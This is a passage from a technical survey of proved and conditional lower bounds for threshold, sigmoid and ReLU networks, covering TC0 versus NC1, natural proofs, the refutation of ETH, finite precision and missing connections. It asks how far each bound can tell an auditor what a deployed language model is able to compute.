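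Some networks of realistic size are small enough for the proved limits to apply. For example, a network of ten million threshold gates cannot compute the inner product of the two halves of its input if the input is longer than five megabytes. However, few auditors will be concerned about whether a network can compute inner product.

A language model's gate count stays above the bound however long its input is, because the model applies the same units to every token and circuit theory counts each application as a separate gate. Suppose a model has 100 layers of 10,000 units and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token carries about 17 bits and adds a million gates, so the model has roughly 60,000 gates per input bit. Even if its units were threshold gates, a bound linear in the input length could rule out the model only if its constant were in the tens of thousands.

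### The frontier at two and three layers

A lower bound on the number of gates that grows faster than the input length would eventually exceed any fixed number of gates per input bit. For threshold gates, theorists have proved such bounds only for circuits with two and three layers.

| Threshold circuits | Gates that some explicit function needs |
|---|---|
| Two layers, small weights in at least one of them | exponential in n |
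| Two layers, any weights | about n^2.5 |
| Three layers, small weights on the output gate | about n^1.5 |
| Any depth, any weights | proportional to n |

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* credits the n^2.5 bound to a 2026 paper that improved on nearly quadratic bounds from 2016. Both superlinear bounds leave out powers of log n, which matter at practical sizes. The three-layer bound of Kane and Williams is n^1.5/log³n. If its unstated constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the bound for a million input bits is about 126,000 gates, fewer than the number of bits. The bound exceeds the input length only once the input reaches about 600 million bits.

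The hard function may also be "explicit" only in a loose sense. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, note that Suguru Tamaki proved one of the earlier two-layer bounds for a function in E^NP, a class that allows exponential running time and instant answers to NP problems. Nobody expected a small network to compute such a function, so an auditor learns little from ruling it out.

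Much stronger bounds exist for circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates. For three-layer circuits, Johan Håstad proved bounds of about 2^√n four decades ago. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently found an explicit function whose required circuit size grows faster than 2^√n. These results do not extend to neural networks, because computing a single majority gate with AND, OR and NOT gates takes an exponentially large circuit at any fixed depth.

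No proved lower bound on the size of three-layer threshold circuits grows faster than every polynomial, so even a three-layer network of polynomial size might be able to track the ball under the five shuffled cups. Such bounds are also missing for far harder problems. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) gives the best explicit result as Ryan Williams's proof that ACC0 circuits of polynomial size cannot compute everything in NEXP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time. ACC0 circuits have constant depth and can test, for instance, whether the number of 1s is a multiple of six, but they have no majority gates.

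In one respect, the known bounds come close to separating TC0 from NC1. Suppose a constant-depth circuit could follow n shuffles of the cups using n³ wires. It would need 10¹⁸ wires for a million shuffles. But one can cut the list into 10,000 blocks of 100 and use a small circuit to reduce each block to a single shuffle, which takes 10,000 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁰ wires. Two more rounds reduce the 10,000 results to 100 and then to one, and add comparatively few wires. This triples the depth but reduces the number of wires by a factor of about 100 million.

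Any polynomial-size solution therefore leads to a much smaller one with somewhat more layers. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell used this in 2019 to show that a slightly superlinear lower bound would prove that TC0 and NC1 are different. It would be enough to show that problems like this one need n^(1+1/cᵈ) wires at depth d, for a fixed c close enough to 1. Theorists can already prove such a bound for c of about 2.41, but that is too large.

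### Natural proofs

The usual methods have not closed this gap because most known lower-bound arguments, if they worked for more powerful circuits, would also break cryptography, as Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s.

Each of these arguments relies on a property that the target function has but no function computed by a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called such a property natural if a computer can check it from the function's full table of 2ⁿ values in time polynomial in the table's size, and if random functions have it reasonably often. Forster's sign-rank argument uses a natural property, the table's small spectral norm. The norm is easy to calculate, and for a random table of ±1s with N rows it is about 2√N, only twice the minimum.

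A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell it from a truly random function. Suppose small circuits can compute such a function, and someone has found a natural property that no function computed by small circuits has. An attacker can query the unknown function on all 2ⁿ inputs and check its table for the property. A truly random function has the property reasonably often but the pseudorandom one never does, so the check tells them apart. The attack takes around 2ⁿ steps, but the key can be much longer than n bits, and a function with such a long key ought to withstand far more work than that. Natural proofs therefore cannot prove limits on a circuit class that contains secure pseudorandom functions.

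Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed such functions inside TC0 in 1997. The key is a prime p, a number g and a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. To evaluate the function on a bit string x, one multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ for which xᵢ is 1, then raises g to the resulting power modulo p. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply long lists of numbers. They can also raise a fixed g to a power if g, g², g⁴ and so on are built in, because the result is a product of those numbers. Anyone who could tell this function from a random one could also solve the problem that secures Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret over a public line.

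Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks later showed that four layers are enough to compute Naor and Reingold's function. They also proved that two-layer circuits with small weights cannot compute any secure pseudorandom function, but left the three-layer case open. The barrier therefore begins close to the greatest depth for which bounds have been proved.

Williams's algorithmic method, which produced both the NEXP result and the n^2.5 bound, avoids natural proofs by not relying on a property that random functions share. The barrier also depends on the unproved assumption that Diffie–Hellman is secure against ordinary computers. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects that some of the algorithms AI systems are about to find will break cryptosystems now in use. If one broke Diffie–Hellman on ordinary computers, Naor and Reingold's construction would no longer support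 the barrier for TC0. That would give theorists more methods to try, but it would not itself prove a limit on any network.

### Limits that rest on conjectures

Unconditional proofs stop at such shallow circuits, so theorists often prove that a limit holds if some conjecture is true. The most important conjecture for neural networks is that TC0 differs from NC1, since several results about a single forward pass of a transformer depend on it. A conditional limit can lapse suddenly, as many did in October 2026 when the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false.

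The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, as stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), is that there is a constant c > 0 for which no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(cn) steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the length of the list. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it with algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than n. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). A stronger version, SETH, was refuted at the same time. It held that for longer conditions no algorithm can do much better than trying every combination.

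Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every limit that assumed either hypothesis now has a false premise. Some of these limits concern attention, the operation a language model uses to compare each token with the others. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in 2023 that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can approximate attention over n tokens in time noticeably below n² unless the numbers involved are fairly small. Their theorem limits how fast attention can run, not what a network that uses it can compute. The proof remains valid, but the theorem no longer rules out a faster algorithm.

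The conclusion may still hold without the premise. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms speed up many problems that translate efficiently into 3-SAT, but it is not clear that they speed up problems whose solution must be a connected network. The natural translation of connectedness uses on the order of n log n variables. The new algorithms lower the exponent by a factor of only about √log n, so the extra variables outweigh the gain.

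Some limits follow from either of two conjectures. *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025) considers two-layer networks with no activation function that multiply a vector of length N by the ±1 table of inner product mod 2. If SETH or the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture holds, the size of such a network must grow faster than N^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0. The best unconditional bound is proportional to N log N. SETH implies the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, but the reverse is not known, so the limit could still hold under the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture if SETH were refuted.

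All of these limits describe what happens as inputs grow without end, and the refutation of ETH has changed very little at practical sizes. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm in the main text stops trying every combination only at 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A better version in an appendix does so at 2^131071, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search. An auditor who had relied on ETH to argue that a system couldn't solve large 3-SAT problems could no longer make that argument, though the algorithm gives the system no new ability. Even before the refutation, the argument proved nothing about any particular size.

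The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 is still open. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October, and none of them separates the two classes. Most complexity theorists still expect a separation, but their expectations have had a mixed record lately. ETH is one example, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is another. Aaronson recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the exponent is 2, and OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4.

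Experts also disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. Lance Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog on 24 November 2026 that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". The next day Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

Even a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would not immediately help an auditor, because it might show that circuits fail only on inputs far longer than any a deployed model receives.

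### What the new unconditional bounds cover

The refutation of ETH has also produced new limits, because a fast algorithm can lead to a lower bound. Wu and Wang describe an argument that starts by assuming that a small circuit can output any requested bit of an exponentially long solution to a very hard problem. A machine could then guess this circuit, use the fast algorithm to count the problem's conditions that the solution violates, and accept if the count is zero. This would solve the problem faster than the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem permits, so the small circuit cannot exist. (The theorem says that some problems solvable in a given time are not solvable in much less, even by guessing.)

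With this argument, OpenAI proved that some function in E^NP needs on the order of m√(log m) two-input gates at infinitely many input lengths m. Wu and Wang extended the bound to circuits that contain some gates with unlimited inputs. These can include majority gates, as long as there are at most a small constant times m/log m of them. The circuits can have any depth, but for a million input bits the factor √(log m) is only about 4.5, and the constant in front is unspecified.

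In October 2026, the best proved lower bound on general circuits of two-input gates, for functions that ordinary programs can compute, was 3.5n gates, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs*. In November, OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication produced, as a by-product, a superlinear bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked translation of the result into ordinary circuits. It shows that there is some η > 0 such that, for all sufficiently large w, a circuit that solves the problem for 2ʷ words of 2w bits each needs more than (N × w^η − 3N)/4 gates, where N = 2w × 2ʷ is the total number of input bits.

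This bound on two-input gates covers far more kinds of network than a bound on threshold gates does. When the number format is fixed, each multiplication, addition or activation takes a constant number of two-input gates. So if a network solves element distinctness, its total number of arithmetic operations must grow faster than the input size, whatever its depth, weights and activation functions. The same applies to the combined operations of many runs of a model, as long as the software around it does little computation itself.

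The bound is nevertheless vacuous at every practical size. A circuit that depends on all N bits needs at least N − 1 two-input gates to read them, so the new formula improves on that minimum only when w^η exceeds 7. The proof gives no value for η. If it were 0.1, w would have to be above 280 million, and the list would contain more than 2^280,000,000 words. By comparison, a network that does one 16-bit schoolbook multiplication per input bit already uses more than 256 gates per bit.

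The result also doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. Element distinctness is in TC0, because a circuit can compare every pair of words at once and then check that no pair matches, using a constant number of layers and polynomially many gates. Shallow networks can therefore solve the problem, and the bound shows only that doing so takes slightly more resources than reading the input.

Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) gives OpenAI's lower bound for multiplying two n-by-n matrices as n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, in any circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides exact numbers. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million. Multiplying by a fixed weight does not count, so the bound sets a minimum only on how often a network must multiply or divide values that both depend on the input.

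Adding ReLUs or threshold gates to such a network does not remove this limit if the inputs are exact real numbers. On some small region of inputs, each ReLU either outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged, and each threshold gate is constant. The network is then an arithmetic circuit on that region, and such a circuit must multiply matrices correctly everywhere if it does so on a region.

This argument fails at finite precision, because rounded numbers do not fill a region. A network can also pack several small whole numbers into one large number, multiply once, and separate the results by their digits. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* notes that nobody has proved the n^2.25 bound for Boolean circuits, and a network on real hardware is a Boolean circuit.

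The permanent has a similar status. Anthropic's proof shows that computing it for an n-by-n matrix takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound for a 100-by-100 matrix is about 5,700 operations, which is less than the 10,000 entries the circuit has to read.

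## What changes when gates are sigmoids or ReLUs instead of thresholds

The lower bounds for parity and inner product assume threshold gates, but today's networks use other activations. Training measures how the output changes when each weight changes slightly, and a threshold gate's output usually doesn't change. Designers therefore choose activations with a slope. The simplest is the ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from language models. Gemma 3 uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 use SwiGLU, which multiplies one weighted sum by a smoothed ReLU of another.

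Sigmoid and ReLU networks can do anything a threshold circuit can. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) replaces a threshold gate that has whole-number weights with ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z), where z is the gate's weighted sum minus its threshold. This difference is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is −1 or less. A single sigmoid unit also works if its weights are large. For example, the sigmoid of 20(z + ½) is within 0.00005 of the gate's output.

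An auditor can apply a limit on threshold circuits to a sigmoid network only if some threshold circuit of known size can simulate that network.

### A staircase for each sigmoid

*On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits*, by Maass, Schnitger and Sontag, shows how threshold gates can imitate a sigmoid gate. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a staircase of 100 steps, each 0.01 high, can stay within 0.01 of it. Each step is one threshold gate, and all 100 gates have the same inputs and weights but different thresholds. The next layer already sums its inputs, so it can add up the steps without making the circuit deeper.

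The steps must be fine enough that their errors do not change the answer. Suppose the network has s units, d layers, weights of at most W, and "yes" and "no" outputs separated by ε. If every unit in one layer is off by δ, the sum entering a unit in the next layer is off by at most Wsδ. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so that unit's output is off by at most a quarter of this. By the last layer, the first layer's errors may have grown by a factor of about (Ws)^(d−1), so they must start below ε divided by that factor. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* puts the resulting size at about (Ws)^d/ε threshold gates, ignoring logarithmic factors, at the same depth d.

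This increase does not matter for a class such as TC0, because (Ws)^d/ε is polynomial in n when the depth d is constant and s, W and 1/ε are polynomial. Maass and colleagues conclude that, at each fixed depth, sigmoid networks of this kind compute exactly the same functions as threshold circuits with small weights. The sigmoid network's weights can even have polynomially many digits if the threshold circuit may be deeper by a constant factor. So if TC0 differs from NC1, constant-depth sigmoid networks of polynomial size can't track the ball under the five cups either.

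Exponential lower bounds also carry over to sigmoid networks. Two-layer threshold circuits with small weights need about 2^(n/2) gates to compute inner product mod 2. A two-layer sigmoid network can be converted into such a circuit with about (Ws)²/ε gates, so it needs at least about 2^(n/4) units to compute the same function when its weights are small and its separation is not small.

Smaller lower bounds become too weak to be useful when a sigmoid network is converted to threshold gates. Computing the inner product of two strings of a million bits each takes at least 500,000 threshold gates at any depth. A three-layer sigmoid network with s units, weights up to 10 and a separation of 0.1 can be simulated with about 10,000 × s³ threshold gates. That number exceeds 500,000 once s reaches 4, so the simulation proves only that the network needs at least four units.

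Some functions need fewer units or wires with sigmoids or ReLUs than with threshold gates, so even a better simulation by threshold circuits could not remove all of the overhead. The table covers parity, inner product mod 2 and selection (looking up one of n stored bits by its address). Its entries assume exact arithmetic, and those marked "about" omit constant factors.

| Task and measure | Threshold gates | ReLUs | Sigmoids |
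|---|---|---|---|
| Parity at three layers, wires | at least about n^1.125 | 3n are enough | 3n are enough |
| Inner product at any depth, units | at least n/2 | at least n/2 | about √(n log n) are enough |
| Selection at any depth, units | at least about n/log n | about √n are enough | about √n are enough |

### One wire that carries a count

Maass and colleagues gave an early example of this advantage. Two n-member committees vote on a proposal, and the network must determine whether exactly one of them has a majority in favour. A two-layer network can do this for every n with five sigmoid units, but not with any fixed number of threshold gates.

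Let u and v be the committees' margins, meaning votes for minus votes against, and let n be odd so that neither is zero. The function g(x) = σ(x − 1) + σ(−x − 1), where σ is the sigmoid, has the same value at x and −x and increases as x moves away from zero. Since u − v is further from zero than u + v exactly when u and v have opposite signs, g(u − v) − g(u + v) is positive when the committees disagree and negative when they agree. Each g takes two sigmoid units, and a fifth unit outputs the sign of the difference. If the margins are first divided by n, the separation between the two cases shrinks no faster than about 1/n².

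The saving is larger for parity. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that constant-depth threshold circuits need more than linearly many wires to compute it, while *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* describes a three-layer sigmoid network that computes it with 3n wires.

The first layer is a single unit that takes all n bits as input, each with weight 1/n. If m of the bits are 1, it outputs σ(m/n). For 100 bits, it outputs about 0.6225 when 50 are 1 and 0.6248 when 51 are.

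The second layer has n units, each of which takes its only input from the first unit. The k-th unit tests whether m is at least k. Its cut-off lies between the first unit's outputs for k − 1 and k ones. The unit multiplies the distance between its input and that cut-off by 12n ln(10n), which is about 8,290 for 100 bits. This puts its output within 1/(10n) of 0 or 1.

The output unit weights these n values with alternating signs, as in the threshold construction for parity. The n errors add up to at most 0.1, so the network outputs more than 0.83 for an odd number of 1s and less than 0.17 for an even number.

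For 100 bits, the sigmoid network uses 300 wires, while the two-layer threshold circuit uses 10,100. A threshold gate outputs only one bit, so every gate in that circuit has to count the inputs separately. The sigmoid network counts them once and sends the count along a wire. The same method works for every function that depends only on the number of 1s.

The construction also works with ReLUs. The first unit then outputs m itself, and n more units produce the zigzag m − 2ReLU(m − 1) + 2ReLU(m − 2) − …, which is 1 for odd m and 0 for even m.

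The proof that threshold circuits need more wires applies only to very long inputs. At three layers, Impagliazzo and colleagues' bound of n^1.125/4.24 wires exceeds 3n only when the input is longer than about 700 million bits. At two layers, the sigmoid network's advantage disappears, because with small weights and noticeable separation it needs about n²/log²n wires for parity, nearly as many as the threshold construction uses.

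### Sigmoids can multiply, and ReLUs cannot

The inner product of two binary strings, the number of positions where both have a 1, appears as a digit in an ordinary multiplication. For 1101 and 1011, we reverse the first string, read both as decimal numbers, and multiply them to get 1011 × 1011 = 1,022,121. The fourth digit from the right is the inner product, 2. For 1101 and 1010, the product is 1011 × 1010 = 1,021,110, and the same digit is 1. Reversing the first string makes each pair of corresponding positions contribute to that digit. Longer strings need more space between the digits so that nothing carries over.

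Four sigmoid units can multiply two numbers because the sigmoid is curved. For small a and b, the expression

σ(t + a + b) − σ(t + a) − σ(t + b) + σ(t)

is very close to a × b times a constant, which depends on how sharply the sigmoid bends at t. Larger numbers can be scaled down first.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* uses this to compute inner product mod 2. The network divides the strings into about √(n log n) blocks, multiplies the two numbers for each block with four units, and adds up the products. One group of binary digits in the sum holds the full inner product, and the last digit of that group is the answer. A chain of units extracts the sum's digits one at a time until it reaches the answer. For two strings of a million bits, this takes about 22,000 units, less than a twentieth of the 500,000 threshold gates that the task requires.

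This network is about 4,500 layers deep because the chain reads one digit per layer. As long as the depth grows with n, however slowly, a related construction uses a number of units that grows more slowly than n.

ReLU networks have no such shortcut. In *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) used communication complexity to prove that such networks need a number of units proportional to n for inner product and for disjointness. The bound also holds for other activations made of a fixed number of straight pieces.

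The halving argument for threshold gates also applies to ReLUs. A first-layer unit's sum adds a number that depends on Alice's string to one that depends on Bob's. Keeping a suitable half of each player's strings fixes the sum's sign, so the ReLU outputs either 0 on all of them or the sum itself. Either way, its output is still a part from Alice plus a part from Bob, so the same step works at each later unit. After one halving per unit, the network's answer is constant on the remaining strings. The network therefore needs at least n/2 units to compute the function, as with threshold gates, whatever its weights and depth. A sigmoid's output doesn't split this way even when the sign is fixed, because a sigmoid is curved on both sides of zero.

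### Lower bounds that carry over

Some bounds on specific functions extend to sigmoid networks, but theorists had to prove them again. The sigmoid versions here cover networks whose weights are at most polynomial in n and whose separation is at least one over a polynomial in n.

*Computing with Almost Optimal Size Neural Networks* proves that a d-layer network needs nearly d × n^(1/(d−1)) gates to compute the parity of n bits, whether the gates are thresholds or sigmoids. The proof uses the fact that a ratio of two low-degree polynomials can closely approximate either activation. Sigmoids therefore save hardly any gates on parity, though they do save wires.

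*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* extends Kane and Williams's bound of about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires for three layers. The original proof relies on fixing some inputs so that most first-layer gates become constant. But a sigmoid unit always responds slightly to the remaining inputs, and later layers could amplify that response.

The new proof replaces such a unit with a polynomial instead of a constant. Once most inputs are fixed, the unit's sum usually stays within a short interval, where a few terms of a Taylor series match the sigmoid very closely. Adding low-degree polynomials gives another low-degree polynomial, so each second-layer unit can merge all the polynomials it receives into one. This leaves a small circuit plus one polynomial, and there are too few such combinations to compute every table in the modified version of Andreev's function.

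The n^2.5 wire bound for Andreev's function still holds, even though a network with 3n wires can compute parity. Andreev's function depends on the positions of the 1s as well as their number, and a single count does not record the positions. For sigmoid networks with more than three layers, nobody has proved that any explicit function needs more than linearly many wires.

The paper also shows that a sigmoid network with noticeably fewer than n^(1/(2(d−1))) units matches parity on barely more than half of all inputs.

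The large open questions are no easier for the newer activations. Vardi and colleagues show this for reasonably smooth functions computable in exponential time. Proving that four-layer ReLU networks of polynomial size can't approximate one of these functions would prove that two-layer threshold circuits of polynomial size can't compute every function computable in exponential time, which is an old open problem. Krishnan and Mossel similarly show that an explicit yes-or-no function would lie outside TC0 if no constant-depth ReLU network with polynomial size and weights of polynomially many bits could compute it.

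### Unlimited weights and VC dimension

All the sigmoid bounds so far require either small weights or a separation that isn't tiny. Without either condition, the usual first step of a proof fails. That step replaces the weights of each gate in a threshold circuit with whole numbers of limited size, without changing any gate's output. Changing a sigmoid's weights changes its output, so one can't adjust the units separately.

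*Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) treats all the weights of a ReLU network together. It shows that if the depth is constant and the number of units polynomial, weights with polynomially many bits can compute any yes-or-no function that real weights can. These networks therefore stay inside TC0, even with arbitrary weights and no separation. The simulation is useful only at small depths, because its first step copies units so that each one feeds a single other unit. For 1,000 units in ten layers, this can produce more than 10¹⁸ copies.

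Nobody has an equivalent result for sigmoids beyond two layers. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds*, sigmoid networks with unlimited weights and no required separation might compute functions outside TC0 with only three layers. The main tool for studying sigmoid networks is VC dimension, which comes from learning theory. An architecture's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of input points for which it can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers by changing its weights. A single threshold gate with two real-valued inputs has VC dimension 3 because it can produce all eight patterns for three points that are not in a line, but for any four points at least one pattern is impossible.

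Pascal Koiran used VC dimension to prove a bound for the selection function, which takes a table of n bits and an address of log n bits and returns the table bit at that address. If a sigmoid network computes this function, fixing the table adds a constant to the sum at each unit, which is equivalent to changing the unit's bias. The remaining network reads only the address, and changing its biases can produce any pattern of answers on the n addresses, so its VC dimension is at least n.

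Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre proved that a sigmoid network with s units and m adjustable parameters has VC dimension at most proportional to s²m². Here the adjustable parameters are the s biases, so s⁴ must be at least proportional to n, and s must be at least proportional to n^(1/4). For a table of about a million bits, this gives a lower bound of 32 units, up to a constant factor.

Two-layer networks have a much better bound, with no hidden constants. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* shows that varying the biases of a two-layer sigmoid network with s units gives VC dimension at most 2s log₂(12s). Such a network therefore needs at least about 28,500 units to look up a bit in a table of 2²⁰ bits, whatever its weights and however small its separation. An auditor could use this figure directly, but it does not apply to three-layer networks, where Koiran's construction needs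 only about √n units.

Kratsios and colleagues prove that every fixed feedforward network made from standard components has finite VC dimension, even with unlimited weights. This covers GELU, SwiGLU and transformers with a fixed input length. Each such architecture therefore has some number v such that, on any v + 1 inputs, at least one pattern of answers is impossible whatever the weights. The theorem gives no usable value for v and, like a counting argument, doesn't identify the impossible patterns.

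### Activations that remove the limit

Kratsios and colleagues' theorem excludes activations that oscillate forever, such as sine and cosine, which can make a network far more powerful. A single unit that applies cos(πz) to the number of 1s in its input outputs 1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd, for inputs of any length. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that a two-layer ReLU network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) units to add m numbers modulo p. Parity is the case p = 2, so the number of units it needs grows at least in proportion to the input length.

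With exact real arithmetic, two units can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits. The first is a sigmoid that gives each of the 2ⁿ inputs a different output value. For almost any choice of its weights, whole-number multiples of these values add up to zero only if every multiplier is zero. The second unit multiplies the sigmoid's output by a weight ω and takes the sine. By Kronecker's theorem, some ω brings the 2ⁿ resulting angles as close as we like to any chosen set of angles, up to full turns. We can therefore choose ω so that the sine is close to 1 on every "yes" input and close to −1 on every "no" input.

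Such examples don't require an oscillating activation. Maass describes a construction by Eduardo Sontag in which two units with a smooth activation that never decreases can compute any Boolean function if the weights are large enough.

Dmitry Yarotsky proved a similar result for continuous functions in 2021. A network whose units each apply sine or arcsine can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so a closer approximation requires different weights but no more units. Yarotsky called such activations superexpressive and showed that most activations used in practice are not.

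A limit based on size alone is therefore impossible for some activations. In the two-unit network, the first unit's weights are the same for every function, so ω must encode the whole table of answers. There are 2^1024 functions of ten bits, so ω needs at least 1,024 bits. For functions of 40 bits, it would need about a trillion, which is more than any ordinary number format has.

### What finite precision restores

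If each weight has a fixed number of bits, a counting argument limits which functions a network can compute, whatever its activations. A two-unit network with ten inputs has about 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, they have 2^208 possible settings, so the network can compute at most a tiny fraction of the 2^1024 Boolean functions of ten inputs. The same argument limits the VC dimension, because a network needs at least 2^v settings to produce every pattern of outputs on v input points. So v can't exceed the total number of bits in the weights.

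Rounding also breaks the constructions that outperform threshold gates. In the parity network, the first unit's output lies between 0.5 and 0.731. Half-precision floating point, a common 16-bit format, has about 470 numbers in that range. With 500 input bits there are 501 possible counts, so at least two neighbouring counts give the same output, and no later layer can distinguish them. A designer could fix this by dividing the inputs among several counting units.

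The inner-product network fails by a much wider margin. For two strings of a million bits, the paper's error bound requires the first layer's outputs to be accurate to about 27,000 binary digits.

No other network of that size could replace it at low precision. Suppose each unit adds up its inputs exactly, applies an activation that never decreases, and rounds the result to b bits. Its output has at most 2^b possible values, so Alice and Bob can find it by binary search, asking b times whether the sum reaches some cut-off. Fixing each answer halves their sets of strings. After b halvings the output is constant, whatever the shape of the activation. A network that computes inner product mod 2 therefore needs at least n/(2b) units at any depth.

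With 16-bit outputs and two strings of a million bits, the network needs at least 31,250 units. The sigmoid network has only about 22,000, so no choice of weights can make it work at this precision. GELU falls slightly before it rises, so each unit takes one extra halving, which lowers the bound to about 29,400.

For ReLUs, rounding weakens this bound from n/2 to n/32. The n/2 bound relies on each unit passing on its exact sum, which splits into Alice's part and Bob's. A rounded sum may not split this way, so the argument again has to fix all 16 bits. Both bounds are far too small to rule out a language model with tens of thousands of units per input bit.

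Uchizawa and Abe extended their bound for disjointness to sigmoid and ReLU networks with rounded weights and outputs. Rounding lets a sigmoid output exactly 0 when its sum is low enough, so they could count the active units, meaning those with non-zero outputs. If at most e of s units are active at once in a network of depth d, then n is at most a constant times e × d × (log s + 2b + log n)³, so the bound weakens as b increases.

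Finite precision can also remove a limit. Krishnan and Mossel study a function of n bits that multiplies the square roots of the primes matching the positions of the 1s. For 101 it gives √2 × √5, because the first and third primes are 2 and 5. A ReLU network with a few units per layer computes this function exactly in n + 1 layers. To compute it exactly with d layers of w units, w^d must be at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

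The proof counts paths. For a given input, a ReLU network's output is a sum over the paths from input to output whose units are all active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. So the output is always a sum of numbers from one fixed list of about w^d entries. But none of the function's 2ⁿ values is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, so a list with fewer than 2ⁿ entries cannot produce them all.

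A network with ten layers of 10,000 units has about 10⁴⁰ paths, so it cannot compute the function once the input reaches roughly 133 bits, if the bound's hidden constant is near 1. Few lower bounds apply at such a realistic size, but this one requires the output to be an exact irrational number. Krishnan and Mossel point out that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute the output's first N binary digits for any N up to a polynomial in n, so the bound does not limit a network that rounds its output.

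An auditor has to know the precision of every step, including the additions. The n/(2b) bound assumes that a unit adds its inputs exactly and then rounds once. If the hardware rounds after each addition, the total can depend on the order of the additions and may no longer split between Alice and Bob. Park and colleagues showed that rounding errors alone let a network with no activation function represent almost anything.

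Precision is also easier to change than the number of layers or units. Someone who has copied a model's weights can run them in 64-bit arithmetic even if the developer used 8 bits. For inner product, this change lowers the bound from n/16 units to n/128. A certificate that depends on precision covers the model only in the stated number format, and the auditor has to check that the deployed system uses that format.

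## Limits that hold exactly at a given size

Some limits contain no growth rates or unstated constants, so an auditor can calculate them from a model's dimensions alone. Several of them hold because a network that reaches the same internal state on two inputs must give the same output for both. If the correct answers differ, the network is wrong on at least one of the two. Often there is a single pair of inputs on which this happens whatever the weights are, whereas for exclusive-or the failing input depended on the gate's weights.

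### Missing connections

A network's output can't depend on an input if no path of connections leads from that input to the output. Suppose one input is a random bit with no path to the output. Flipping the bit leaves the output unchanged, so the network reports the bit correctly at most half the time. This rules out success on average, which the exclusive-or proof doesn't.

Language models lack some connections by design. Text outside the context window, the tokens that one forward pass takes in, can't affect the output. Most models also have a causal mask, which limits attention at each token to that token and earlier ones. The vectors such a model computes for the first page of a contract therefore don't depend on the second page.

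Some models restrict attention to the last m tokens, including the current one. One such layer can carry information at most m − 1 tokens forward, so L layers can carry it at most L(m − 1) tokens. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096, that is 131,040 tokens. If a password appears only once, 150,000 tokens before the end of the text, it cannot affect the next token.

In a convolutional image network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. With 3 × 3 patches, a unit in the tenth layer depends on a square of 21 × 21 pixels. Many designs then add up the scores from all positions, so they combine evidence from distant parts of the picture only by adding it. Minsky and Papert studied this arrangement in single-layer networks called perceptrons. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, they consider how far such "local" evidence can settle a global property, such as whether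 a drawing is connected (all in one piece). They proved that perceptrons limited to local patches cannot decide whether a drawing is connected.

Three parallel bars are enough to show why. Each bar is 30 pixels long, and each detector covers a patch at most 21 pixels wide. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar.

| Left link goes to | Right link goes to | Is the drawing connected? |
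|---|---|---|
| top | top | no, the bottom bar is separate |
| top | bottom | yes |
| bottom | top | yes |
| bottom | bottom | no, the top bar is separate |

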